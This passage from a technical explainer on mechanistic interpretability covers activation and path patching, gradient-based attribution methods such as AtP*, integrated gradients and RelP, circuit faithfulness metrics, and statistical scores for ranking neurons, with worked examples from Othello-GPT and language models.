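| OR | C | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, denoising A does nothing because B is still inactive, while noising A breaks the behaviour because C needs both. The OR circuit is the redundant case described earlier, so denoising A restores the behaviour and noising it does nothing. Patching one neuron at a time will therefore miss A and B in the AND circuit if the researcher only denoises, and in the OR circuit if they only noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that both patterns can occur in real transformers, for example when one attention head depends on an earlier one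 (AND) or a backup head can replace another (OR).

For this reason, neither noising nor denoising alone shows that a neuron is both necessary and sufficient. In the AND circuit, noising A removes the whole effect, as noising C does, but A cannot produce the behaviour without B. In the OR circuit, denoising A restores the whole effect, as denoising C does, but the model can produce the behaviour without A.

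Even C, which passes both tests, is necessary and sufficient only relative to this pair of inputs. Suppose C also needs a neuron D that is active on both inputs. Patching cannot reveal D, and C appears sufficient only because D is already active in the corrupted run. Passing both tests also doesn't show that C itself detects the relevant pattern. Sun and colleagues warn that a component may look critical because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier components. Here A and B may detect the pattern, and C may only combine their signals.

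### Sweeping from coarse to fine

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large components and moving to smaller ones. The largest useful unit is the residual stream at one token position after one layer. Patching it replaces everything the embedding and the layers so far have written there. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the relevant information is after each layer.

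Meng and colleagues did this on 1,000 factual statements. Corrupting the subject of the sentence lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream after layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, or almost half. As expected, they also found strong effects in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, since the model computes its answer from that position.

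For the same reason, a stream sweep can be uninformative. The games 1.d3 and 1.e6 are one token long, so the stream at that token contains everything that later layers can use, and patching it restores the whole contrast at every layer. The same happens with two longer games that differ only in the last move, because Othello-GPT's attention heads cannot look ahead and the activations at all earlier positions are identical. The sweep becomes useful if, for example, the games differ at move 12 and the researcher measures the prediction after move 20. We would then expect a high score at position 12 in the early layers and at position 20 in the later ones. Attention moves the information in the layers where the score shifts.

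Next, researchers patch the output of each attention block and each MLP block to find which wrote the information. At the last subject token, Meng and colleagues recovered up to 6.6 points by restoring MLP outputs but only 1.6 by restoring attention outputs. The MLP peak largely disappeared when Zhang and Nanda replaced tokens instead of adding noise, so the conclusion about MLP layers depends on how the prompt is corrupted.

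*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Because a single block often contributes too little to measure, the paper restores several neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues did. This makes the effect larger but leaves its exact location among those layers uncertain.

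Attention blocks divide into heads and MLP blocks into neurons. If neuron i has activation aᵢ in the corrupted run and aᵢ* in the clean run, denoising it adds

(aᵢ* − aᵢ) uᵢ

to the stream at that position, where uᵢ is the neuron's fixed output vector. Denoising all the neurons of one layer at one position is the same as denoising that layer's MLP output there, which is a useful check that the code works.

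### When a layer matters but none of its neurons does

Suppose that patching an MLP layer raises the measure from −1.0 to 1.4, an effect of 0.6, but patching its neurons one at a time produces no effect above 0.002. The simplest explanation is that many neurons each contribute a little. If 300 neurons each add 0.008 to the logit difference, each has an effect of 0.002 and together they account for the 0.6. No single neuron would stand out in a ranking, although the layer is important.

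Neurons can also interact, so that their separate effects do not add up to their joint effect. Suppose 100 neurons each add 1 to the input of a later neuron, whose activation is the amount by which its input exceeds 50, or zero if it doesn't. On the clean input all 100 are active, and the later neuron's activation is 50. On the corrupted input none are, and its activation is 0. Denoising any one of them raises the later neuron's input from 0 to 1, still below the threshold, so each has an effect of zero. Noising any one lowers the later neuron's activation from 50 to 49, a loss of 2%. The 100 losses add up to 200%, twice the effect of noising all 100 together.

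Vig and colleagues found a large mismatch of this kind in GPT-2 small. Their "neurons" were single coordinates of the embeddings and of the hidden states between layers, not the MLP neurons discussed here. The effects of patching these one at a time added up to 4.0, but patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that the neurons reinforce one another.

Much of this gap could come from the measure, however. A ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. An effect of 112.3 means the ratio grew 113.3-fold, which takes an increase of about 4.7 in the logit difference. If a thousand values each supplied an equal share of that increase without interacting, each would have an effect of about 0.0047 on its own, and these effects would add up to about 4.7, close to the measured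 4.0. The comparison is rough, because Vig and colleagues averaged over 2,873 prompts and patched several layers at once. They also report that their results held under other measures. Still, the mismatch alone is weak evidence of interaction.

To find a group of neurons that matter jointly, they ranked the neurons by their individual effects and patched the highest-ranked ones together, adding 96 at a time. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of the neurons in this group were in the embedding or the first layer. Ranking first would fail in the threshold example, where every neuron scores zero under denoising. For attention heads, they also tried a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the head that most increases the joint effect. This accounts for the heads already chosen, but it requires patching every remaining head again at each step. It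 too can stall at the start if no single component has any effect.

A coarse sweep can also miss neurons that matter individually. If one neuron in a layer raises the measure by 1 and another lowers it by 1, patching the whole layer may show no effect. Researchers who examine neurons only in high-scoring layers would then miss both.

### Patching one connection

Ordinary patching measures a component's effect through every later component that reads its output. It cannot distinguish two arrangements that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching either one changes the output in both cases. Path patching separates them by letting a change in A reach only one chosen target. If that target is the output, the patch has an effect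 only in the second arrangement.

Kevin Wang and colleagues used the technique to find the IOI circuit, as they describe in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Call the component at the start of the connection the sender and the one at the end the receiver. After saving the activations from both inputs, they do the following:

1. Run the clean input with the sender's activation taken from the corrupted run, and hold every other attention head at its clean value. Save the activation that the receiver would have had.
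2. Run the clean input again with only the receiver changed, to the value from the previous step.
3. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model.

Holding the other heads fixed stops the change from travelling through them, so the result reflects only the connection from sender to receiver. Wang and colleagues recompute the MLP blocks, however, so this connection includes any influence that travels from the sender through an MLP block to the receiver. This is reasonable for a circuit of attention heads, but a study of connections between neurons would have to hold the other MLP neurons fixed too.

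Path patching can also test a complete account of a circuit. In the invented "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, denoising the connections from "Nobel" to the attention head and from "Peace" to the neuron restores the answer. For the noising test, a researcher corrupts every connection except those two and the one from the head to the neuron, and the model still answers correctly. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops this into a general way of stating and testing claims that a behaviour depends only on certain paths.

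Meng and colleagues used a related test on factual recall. They again restored the stream at one layer, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such change. So in their experiments, the early layers affected the answer through MLP blocks in higher layers. This test has the same weakness as their other results, since it also uses noise to corrupt the subject.

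### The cost of patching everything

An exhaustive search needs one forward pass for each neuron, at each position, for each pair of inputs. The table gives the number of patched runs for a single pair in each of the two board-game models.

| What to patch | Othello-GPT, one-move game | Othello-GPT, 20-move game | Leela, all 64 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after each layer | 8 | 160 | 960 |
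| Attention and MLP outputs | 16 | 320 | 1,920 |
| Attention heads | 64 | 1,280 | 23,040 |
| Neurons | 16,384 | 327,680 | 983,040 |

These numbers are manageable for small models, at least for a few pairs of prompts, but they grow quickly for language models, which have more neurons and longer inputs. Kramár and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens it has 2.7 billion neuron nodes, where a node is one neuron at one token. Patching each node once would take about a month at a thousand runs per second, and a hundred pairs would take more than eight years.

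A patch in one layer can't change the layers before it, so a program can save their results and reuse them, starting each run from the patched layer. If the neurons are spread evenly over the layers, this saves about half the computation, which makes little difference to a search of this size.

Patching neurons in groups saves more computation. Kramár and colleagues describe a method that patches nodes in blocks, then tests the individual nodes in the blocks with the largest effects. For the one-move Othello games, blocks of 128 neurons would need 128 runs. If three blocks stood out, testing their neurons would take another 384, or 512 runs in total instead of 16,384. The method can miss a block whose neurons' effects cancel out. Another of their methods patches random subsets of nodes and estimates each node's effect by comparing the runs that patched it with the runs that did not. This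 works well only if the effects roughly add up.

Searching for combinations of neurons or connections between them takes far more computation. The 16,384 neurons of Othello-GPT form about 134 million pairs, so denoising every pair to find all two-neuron AND circuits would take that many runs for a one-move game. Path patching between neurons in different layers would cover about 117 million connections. Researchers therefore reserve exact patching for larger components and for short lists of neurons, which they often choose using gradient-based estimates of patching effects. For example, when Sun and colleagues copy weights between models, they test attention heads exactly but first screen neurons with an estimate.

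## Screening every neuron with gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each neuron, using two forward passes and one backward pass in total. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which other techniques then have to confirm.

### One backward pass for all neurons

Training uses a backward pass to find how the model's error would respond to a small change in each weight. The same computation can find how a measure M would respond to a small change in each activation. Suppose we denoise one neuron, so its activation in the corrupted run changes from a to its clean value a*. If M were a straight-line function of that activation, the change in M would be the distance moved times the slope:

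M(a*) − M(a) ≈ (a* − a) · ∂M/∂a

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so it ignores curvature. The slope comes from the run that receives the patch, which is the corrupted run for denoising and the clean run for noising.

The slope for a neuron has a simple form. Raising aᵢ by 1 adds the neuron's output vector uᵢ to the residual stream, so ∂M/∂aᵢ = uᵢ · g, where g is the gradient of M with respect to the stream just after the neuron's layer. One backward pass computes g at every layer and position, and the estimate for neuron i is

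(aᵢ* − aᵢ) uᵢ · g

The estimate needs only a dot product, whereas an exact patch reruns the later layers. In the Othello example, suppose M is −8 after 1.e6 and 8 after 1.d3, and a neuron's activation is 0.5 in the first run and 2.0 in the second. If uᵢ · g is 0.4 in the corrupted run, the estimated effect is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, or about 4% of the gap of 16.

Nanda counts a backward pass as roughly two forward passes, so the whole screen takes about as much compute as four forward passes. That is enough to score all 16,384 neurons of Othello-GPT on a one-move game. For the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, he estimates that the screen is 30,000 times faster than exact patching. He concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because patching components in groups makes an exact search faster too.

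The estimates for all the neurons of one layer at one position add up to the estimate for the whole layer, so the screen cannot detect interactions between those neurons. In the earlier example of 100 neurons feeding a single neuron with a threshold, the slope in the corrupted run is zero, so the denoising estimate is zero for each of the 100 neurons and for all of them together.

The measure must also have a nonzero slope where the gradient is taken. A measure that records only whether the top answer is right is flat almost everywhere, so nearly every estimate would be zero. KL divergence from the clean run has zero slope at the clean run, where it is at its minimum, so a noising screen that uses it scores every neuron zero. Logit difference has neither problem.

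Nanda found that the approximation is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues also expect gradients to work better on neurons and heads than on whole layers. One likely cause is layer normalisation, which divides the stream by its own size. Patching the entire stream can change its direction completely, whereas patching one neuron usually changes it only slightly.

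### A saturating neuron

The estimate goes wrong when the slope changes between the two activations. Suppose the measure depends on a neuron through M = 4 tanh(a). The tanh function rises steeply near zero and then flattens out towards 1. If the activation is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, an exact patch changes M by

4 tanh(3) − 4 tanh(0) = 3.98

The slope of M is 4(1 − tanh²(a)), which is 4 at a = 0 and about 0.039 at a = 3. The estimated effect is therefore 3 × 4 = 12 for denoising and has a magnitude of 3 × 0.039 = 0.12 for noising.

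The overestimate does little harm because an exact patch will correct it, but the underestimate can make the screen miss the neuron. Suppose another neuron has M = 0.5a and its activation moves from 0 to 1. Its true and estimated effects are both 0.5, so a noising screen would rank it well above the tanh neuron, whose true effect is eight times as large.

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the slope over the whole path between the two activations:

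(a* − a) × (average of ∂M/∂a between a and a*)

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, averaging the slope over the whole path gives exactly 3.98. In practice a program averages the slope at a few points, so the result depends on where they are. Arora and colleagues' formula uses n equally spaced points, with the last at the clean activation. For the tanh neuron this includes the flat end of the path and leaves out the steep start, so ten points give 3.39.

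| Where the slope comes from | Estimated size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Corrupted run | 12.00 |
| Clean run | 0.12 |
| Ten points, the last at the clean activation | 3.39 |
| Midpoints of three equal intervals | 3.97 |
| Midpoints of ten equal intervals | 3.98 |
| Exact patch | 3.98 |

Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so ten points take about as much compute as 30 forward passes, compared with four for plain attribution patching. That is still little compute if the same passes score every neuron. Moving one neuron at a time would be pointless, because ten forward and backward passes take more compute than the exact patch they replace. Scoring thousands of neurons in ten passes requires moving many of them together, and the result then no longer equals the effect of patching each neuron alone.

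Suppose an AND circuit computes M = ab, where both activations are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Patching a alone has an effect of 0 under denoising and 1 under noising. If integrated gradients moves a and b together, the slope with respect to a is b, which averages 0.5 along the path, so each neuron scores 0.5. Each neuron also scores 0.5 in the corresponding OR circuit, M = a + b − ab. Integrated gradients therefore finds the members of both circuits, which neither denoising nor noising does alone, but its scores don't distinguish one kind of circuit from the other.

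### AtP* and the neurons that a gradient misses

Kramár and colleagues studied which important components attribution patching misses. They found two common causes of these misses, saturation and cancellation, and corrected for both in a method they call AtP*.

Saturation occurs mostly in attention. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights. When one token has almost all the weight, the softmax is flat, like tanh at 3. The gradient estimate for patching a query or key is then close to zero, even if the real patch would move the attention to another token. AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For the tanh neuron, this would mean multiplying the exact change in tanh(a), 0.995, by the remaining slope of 4,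 which gives 3.98. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

Measuring MLP neurons' activations after the nonlinear function gives much the same benefit without extra computation. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −2 in the clean run and 3 in the corrupted run. The slope of ReLU at −2 is zero, so an estimate based on the input would be zero. An estimate based on the output would use its change from 0 to 3.

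A neuron's effects can partly cancel, because it can raise M directly and lower it through a later layer. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a true total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

To prevent this, AtP* uses a step called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer's output. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. In an eight-layer model, the estimate is 10 when the layer that carries the indirect effect is blocked, 0 when the neuron's own layer is blocked, and 0.1 when any of the other six is blocked. These add up to 10.6, which the method divides by 7 instead of 8, to allow for the neuron's own layer, giving a score of about 1.5. This is high enough to move the neuron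 up the ranking, though it isn't an accurate estimate of the effect. GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results.

Some direct evidence supports cancellation. For one pair of prompts, "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" and "City: Beijing, Country: China", the researchers examined the three neurons whose ranking GradDrop improved most in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if indirect effects partly cancelled the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

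### Checking the list and bounding what it missed

After ranking the neurons, Kramár and colleagues patch them exactly, starting from the top. This exposes false positives, but it cannot reveal an important neuron that the estimate placed near the bottom. They look for those by patching random subsets of the remaining neurons, the method described earlier, and turn the results into a statistical bound:

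1. Set aside the top K neurons, for example the top 1,024.
2. Patch many random subsets of the rest, including each neuron with a small probability, such as 1%.
3. Call the estimate that these runs give for a neuron's effect d, and its standard error s.
4. Choose a threshold θ, and test the hypothesis that the neuron's true effect is at least θ in size, using t = (θ − |d|) / s.
5. Find the smallest θ for which the test rejects this hypothesis for every remaining neuron.

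The researchers want to rule out a large effect, so their null hypothesis is that one is present, rather than the usual hypothesis of no effect. If d is 0.02 and s is 0.01, they can rule out effects above about 0.043 with 99% confidence, given a large sample. The highest such value among the neurons is the bound for the whole list.

The test assumes that effects roughly add up and follow a normal distribution, and it bounds the effect of one neuron at a time. The 300 weak neurons in the earlier example, which matter only as a group, would each have an effect far below a bound of 0.043. Two neurons in an AND circuit would also be hard to find by denoising, because if each has a 1% chance of being selected, both are selected in only one run in 10,000.

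### Results on neurons

Kramár and colleagues tested the neuron screen on language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find the neurons with the largest true effects, counting the passes used to confirm them by exact patching. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than searching in random order, in blocks or by random subsets. It was only somewhat less effective on an unrelated pair of prompts than on carefully matched pairs. AtP* also found neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low.

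GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many pairs, such as 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an". Cancellation tends to depend on the pair, so a neuron the estimate misses on one pair usually scores high on others. They therefore recommend AtP* for a single pair and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs.

They average the absolute values of the estimates over the pairs, so opposite effects on different pairs don't cancel as they do in their exact measure. This produces false positives, which they accept in order to miss fewer neurons.

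The tests compared only rankings, so they don't show how close the estimated effects were to the exact ones. Most of the evidence also comes from noising. In an additional test on IOI, AtP* ranked attention components notably less accurately under denoising, and the researchers had no satisfactory explanation. Anyone who screens by denoising should therefore check more of the list with exact patches.

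Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied attribution patching to every neuron of six much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task they took the top 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activations with the values from the other input of each pair. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks from the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results. The selected groups clearly matter, but replacing a whole group does not show that each neuron in it matters.

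### Scoring connections

Gradients can also approximate path patching, which tests one connection at a time. For a connection from a sender to a receiver, edge attribution patching computes

(change in the sender's output) · (gradient of M at the receiver's input)

The same three passes provide both quantities, so each further connection needs only a dot product. For neurons, part of that product is the same on every input. Apart from normalisation, neuron i affects neuron j's input through the fixed number uᵢ · wⱼ, where wⱼ is the vector of weights through which neuron j reads the stream. Kramár and colleagues suggest computing these numbers once and reusing them at every token.

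Saturation is a problem here too, because the gradient now passes through the receiver's nonlinear function. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −1 and the change in the sender would raise it by 3. The neuron's activation would go from 0 to 2, but the slope at −1 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. The fix, as with attention, is to add the change to the receiver's input, recompute its activation exactly and use the gradient only from there on.

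A more common remedy is EAP-IG, which combines edge attribution with integrated gradients. It keeps the change in the sender's output but averages the receiver's gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean values. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library, CircuitKIT, that uses EAP-IG by default. Arora and colleagues describe two common versions. One gradually changes the model's input, so every later activation changes with it, and the other changes the internal activations directly. Two programs that both use integrated gradients may therefore give the same neuron different scores.

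### Freezing the nonlinear parts

Jafari and colleagues introduced a cheaper method, RelP, in 2025. Arora and colleagues, who had developed it concurrently, were the first to apply it to single MLP neurons. RelP multiplies the change in activation by a gradient, as attribution patching does, but takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model. The forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass, the program treats certain quantities as constants:

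- In layer normalisation, the size by which the model divides the stream.
- In attention, the attention weights.
- In SiLU, a nonlinear function that multiplies its input x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1, that number.

Llama models need one more rule, because each of their neurons multiplies two values that both depend on the stream. If the values are 2 and 5, their product is 10, but multiplying each by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 5 + 5 × 2 = 20, twice the product. RelP therefore halves the gradient through such products.

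The same idea works on the tanh neuron. At a = 3, we can write 4 tanh(a) as 1.327 × a and hold the 1.327 constant. Multiplying 1.327 by the activation's change of 3 gives an effect of 3.98 from a single backward pass. This estimate is exact because the corrupted activation is zero. If that activation were 1, the estimate would be 1.327 × 2 = 2.65, while the true effect would be 0.93.

Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, it gives a score of zero to any neuron that matters only by changing where a later head attends, however large its effect. An exact patch would detect such a neuron, and plain attribution patching might too, unless the head is saturated.

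RelP's advantage is less clear for larger components. Arora and colleagues also ran it on MIB, the benchmark described earlier, using connections between heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1. Its average CMD, where lower is better, was 0.08. Edge attribution patching with a single plain gradient also averaged 0.08, and the two versions with integrated gradients averaged 0.10 and 0.16. Random selection averaged 0.74.

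### Faithfulness and completeness

A ranking becomes a circuit when researchers take its top k neurons and test them as a group. Write m(M) for the average logit difference of the full model, and m(∅) for its value when every neuron is ablated. Let m(C) be the value when only the circuit C keeps its normal activations, and m(M∖C) the value when everything except the circuit does. Arora and colleagues then define

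faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour alone, and a completeness of 0, because nothing of the behaviour is left without it. Suppose the logit difference is 5 for the full model and 1 when everything is ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is 3.8 / 4 = 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, the completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. (Integrated gradients has an unrelated property with the same name, which is that the scores of all the inputs add up to the total change.)

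A circuit can have perfect scores and still omit neurons that are involved. In the OR circuit above, either A or B can activate C. The circuit made of A and C has a faithfulness of 1, because A activates C without B, and a completeness of 0, because ablating C removes the behaviour. It omits B, even though B can activate C just as well as A.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". Each matched input switches the subject between singular and plural. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers computed the scores on 300 pairs and evaluated the resulting circuits on 40 others.

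With ten-step integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than equally good circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Switching the scoring method to RelP closed the gap and produced the circuit of about 200 neurons described earlier, with near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also needed only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. The autoencoders were eight times as wide as the activations they reconstruct, and the researchers allowed their reconstruction errors to join the circuit as extra nodes. Neurons need no extra training and have no reconstruction error. In Gemma 2, a different family of models, neurons again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and remained competitive with autoencoder features.

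The list is easier to interpret at some positions than others. The researchers inspected a larger circuit of 500 nodes for the pattern in the example. At the subject and the word after it, the top neurons were mostly in the middle layers and generally tracked whether the noun was singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, many were in the final layers and tracked the form of the verb. One neuron in layer 19 appears at all three positions, so the 500 nodes correspond to fewer than 500 different neurons.

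They also repeated the experiment without matched inputs, multiplying each neuron's gradient by its activation instead of by the difference in activation between two runs. Neurons still gave smaller circuits than the other parts of the model. This result is useful for Othello-GPT, where a good matched game can be hard to construct. However, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is far too many for a person to read.

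The figure of 200 is not directly comparable with results from other software. CircuitKIT, a library by Seth and colleagues, by default defines an MLP "neuron" as one coordinate of the residual stream that the block reads and writes. A similar definition made circuits about 100 times larger in Llama. Users have to change a setting to score hidden units, which are what this discussion calls neurons. They also fix the size of the circuit in advance, and most of the library's experiments use the same size setting, so the size of those circuits is not evidence of how many neurons the task needs.

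Their tests of GPT-2 small on IOI, with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, show how much faithfulness depends on the ablation. They scored each circuit twice, replacing everything outside it with values from the corrupted run the first time and with zeros the second. They divided both scores by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 1 means full recovery.

| Method | Faithfulness, corrupted values outside | Faithfulness, zeros outside | Share of the known IOI heads among its top 15 components |
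|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| The same, with a curved integration path | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| Contextual decomposition, which uses no gradients | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

The three gradient methods tie when activations are replaced with corrupted values but differ widely when they are replaced with zeros, and the method that recovered the most known heads has the lowest score on zeros. Contextual decomposition, which splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part, scores well both ways. None of its top 15 components is a known head, and twelve are MLP blocks, but the known circuit lists only heads, so a method that selects MLP blocks cannot match it. The earlier evidence that zero ablation does a lot of unrelated damage is a reason to give the zero scores less weight.

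## Ranking neurons by how their activity tracks a property

Statistical selection compares a neuron's activity only with a label on the input, so unlike attribution patching, it needs no matched pairs, replacement values or gradients. It can therefore find neurons that track a property before anyone knows which behaviour depends on them.

### Label, record, score, sort

1. Choose a property and collect many inputs, some with the property and some without it. In Othello-GPT the property might be that e3 is a legal move.
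2. Run the model once on each input and record the activation of every neuron at the relevant token.
3. Score each neuron by how closely its activations follow the label.
4. Sort the neurons by score and keep the top k.

One forward pass reads every neuron at once, so 2,000 labelled positions need only 2,000 passes, however many neurons the model has.

The choice of inputs without the property largely determines which neurons the ranking finds. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda et al., 2023) gives the example of a search for neurons that respond to politicians. If the other inputs are names of non-politicians, a neuron that responds to anything political will score well. If they are random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will also score well. The same thing can happen in a search for neurons that track whether e3 is a legal move. In many positions e3 is illegal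 because a disc is already on it, so a neuron that only detects whether e3 is empty would score well. Restricting the comparison to positions where e3 is empty removes that neuron from the top of the list.

### The scores and their weaknesses

For inputs with the property, let m₁ be a neuron's mean activation, s₁ the standard deviation of its activation and n₁ the number of inputs. Let m₀, s₀ and n₀ be the same quantities for inputs without the property.

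**Difference of means.** The simplest score is

m₁ − m₀

Researchers usually take the absolute value of the difference of means, since a neuron that is less active when the property is present is also informative. This score doesn't account for how much the activations vary. Suppose a neuron's activation is 160 on one of the 200 inputs with the property and 0 on every other input. Its difference of means is 0.8, the same as for a neuron whose activation is reliably 0.8 higher when the property is present. Neurons with large activations also tend to get large scores, whether or not they separate the classes well.

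**t-statistic.** Dividing the difference by its standard error corrects for the variation:

t = (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Two neurons might each have a difference of means of 0.8, with 200 inputs in each class. If the first has a standard deviation of 0.4 in both classes, its standard error is √(0.16/200 + 0.16/200) = 0.04 and t = 20. If the second has a standard deviation of 1.6 in both classes, its standard error is 0.16 and t = 5. The neuron with the single activation of 160 gets t = 1.

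The t-statistic measures how sure we can be that the means differ, not how well the neuron detects the property. It grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The last row of the table assumes normally distributed activations and a threshold halfway between the two means.

| | Standard deviation 0.4 | Standard deviation 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| t with 200 inputs per class | 20 | 5 |
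| t with 20,000 inputs per class | 200 | 50 |
| Inputs that the threshold classifies correctly | 84% | 60% |

With 200 inputs per class, a neuron with a t-statistic of 5 is only slightly better than a coin toss at detecting the property, even though a t that large would arise by chance less than once in a million tests of a single neuron. With 20,000 inputs per class, an equally poor detector has a t of 50. We can therefore compare t-statistics between neurons tested on the same inputs, but not between experiments of different sizes.

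**F-statistic.** A square in Othello has three states (mine, yours and empty), and a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) handles any number of classes. With G classes, n inputs in all and an overall mean of m,

F = [Σ n_g (m_g − m)² / (G − 1)] / [Σ (a − m_g)² / (n − G)]

The numerator measures how far the class means lie from the overall mean, and the denominator measures how much activations vary within a class. With two classes of equal size, F equals t², so the two neurons above score 400 and 25. F does not show which class differs. For example, if the three states are equally common, a neuron active only on "mine" squares can have the same F as one active only on "empty" squares.

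**Mutual information.** All three scores so far compare averages, so they miss a neuron whose averages are equal. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 1 when the property is present, and is 0 half the time and 2 half the time when it is absent. Both means are 1, so the difference, t and F are all zero, although the activation determines the label exactly. Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation a reduces uncertainty about the label y:

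I(a; y) = Σ_y ∫ p(a, y) log₂[p(a, y) / (p(a) p(y))] da

If the two classes are equally common, this neuron scores 1 bit, the maximum. The two neurons in the table score about 0.49 and 0.04 bits, and these values don't grow with the size of the dataset. The distributions in the formula are unknown, so a program has to estimate them from samples, which is slow, and the estimate depends on the method. A high score also doesn't mean the information is easy to use. No single threshold on the 0-1-2 neuron classifies more than 75% of the inputs correctly.

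**Probe weights.** Another approach trains one linear probe on all the neurons of a layer and scores each neuron by the size of its weight, |wⱼ|. Training minimises

prediction error + λ₁ Σ|wⱼ| + λ₂ Σwⱼ²

Setting λ₁ and λ₂ to zero gives an ordinary probe. The λ₁ term is the L1 (lasso) penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the λ₂ term is the L2 (ridge) penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely makes them zero. Using both gives the elastic net.

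A probe's weights are fitted jointly, which is useful but makes individual weights hard to interpret. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the best prediction requires their weights to sum to 1. Without a penalty, weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 11 and −10 all predict equally well. An L2 penalty favours 0.5 and 0.5. An L1 penalty rules out 11 and −10, but it tends to keep only one of two nearly identical neurons and give the other a weight of zero. A neuron that tracks the property well can therefore end up at the bottom of the ranking.

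A probe can also give a large weight to a neuron whose activity is unrelated to the property. If neuron A equals the property plus some noise, and neuron B equals the same noise, subtracting B from A recovers the property exactly, so the probe gives B as large a weight as A. Weights also depend on scale, because a neuron whose activations are ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to make the same contribution. Rescaling every neuron to the same standard deviation before training avoids this.

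**F1-score at a threshold.** If we count a neuron as firing whenever its activation is above some threshold, we can score it as a detector. Precision is the share of its firings that are correct, and recall is the share of inputs with the property on which it fires. The F1-score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a neuron fires on 980 of the 990 positions that have a property, and on 10 positions that lack it. Its precision and recall are both 980/990, so its F1-score is about 0.99.

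This result depends on how common the property is in the dataset. If 990 positions lacked the property, the neuron fired wrongly on about 1% of them. With 99,000 such positions and the same error rate, it would fire wrongly 1,000 times, and its precision would fall to 0.49 and its F1-score to 0.66. On a dataset split evenly between the classes, a neuron that fires on every input has an F1-score of 0.67, so that is the baseline. The score also depends on the threshold, and choosing the best threshold on the inputs used for scoring inflates every neuron's score.

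Gurnee and colleagues found a case of this problem. One neuron had an F1-score above 0.95 as a detector of the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled tokens to lower the score.

Some neurons detect only a special case of the property. Suppose e3 is legal in 200 positions and illegal in another 200, and a neuron's activation is 1 in the 20 legal positions where a capture runs along one particular diagonal and 0 in all the others. Its t is 4.7, below that of the noisy neuron in the table, and its F1-score is only 0.18 because its recall is 0.1. But its precision is 1, so sorting by precision would put it at the top. Later work on Othello-GPT fits decision trees to the neurons, which avoids having to guess such special cases in advance.

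### How much the choice of score matters

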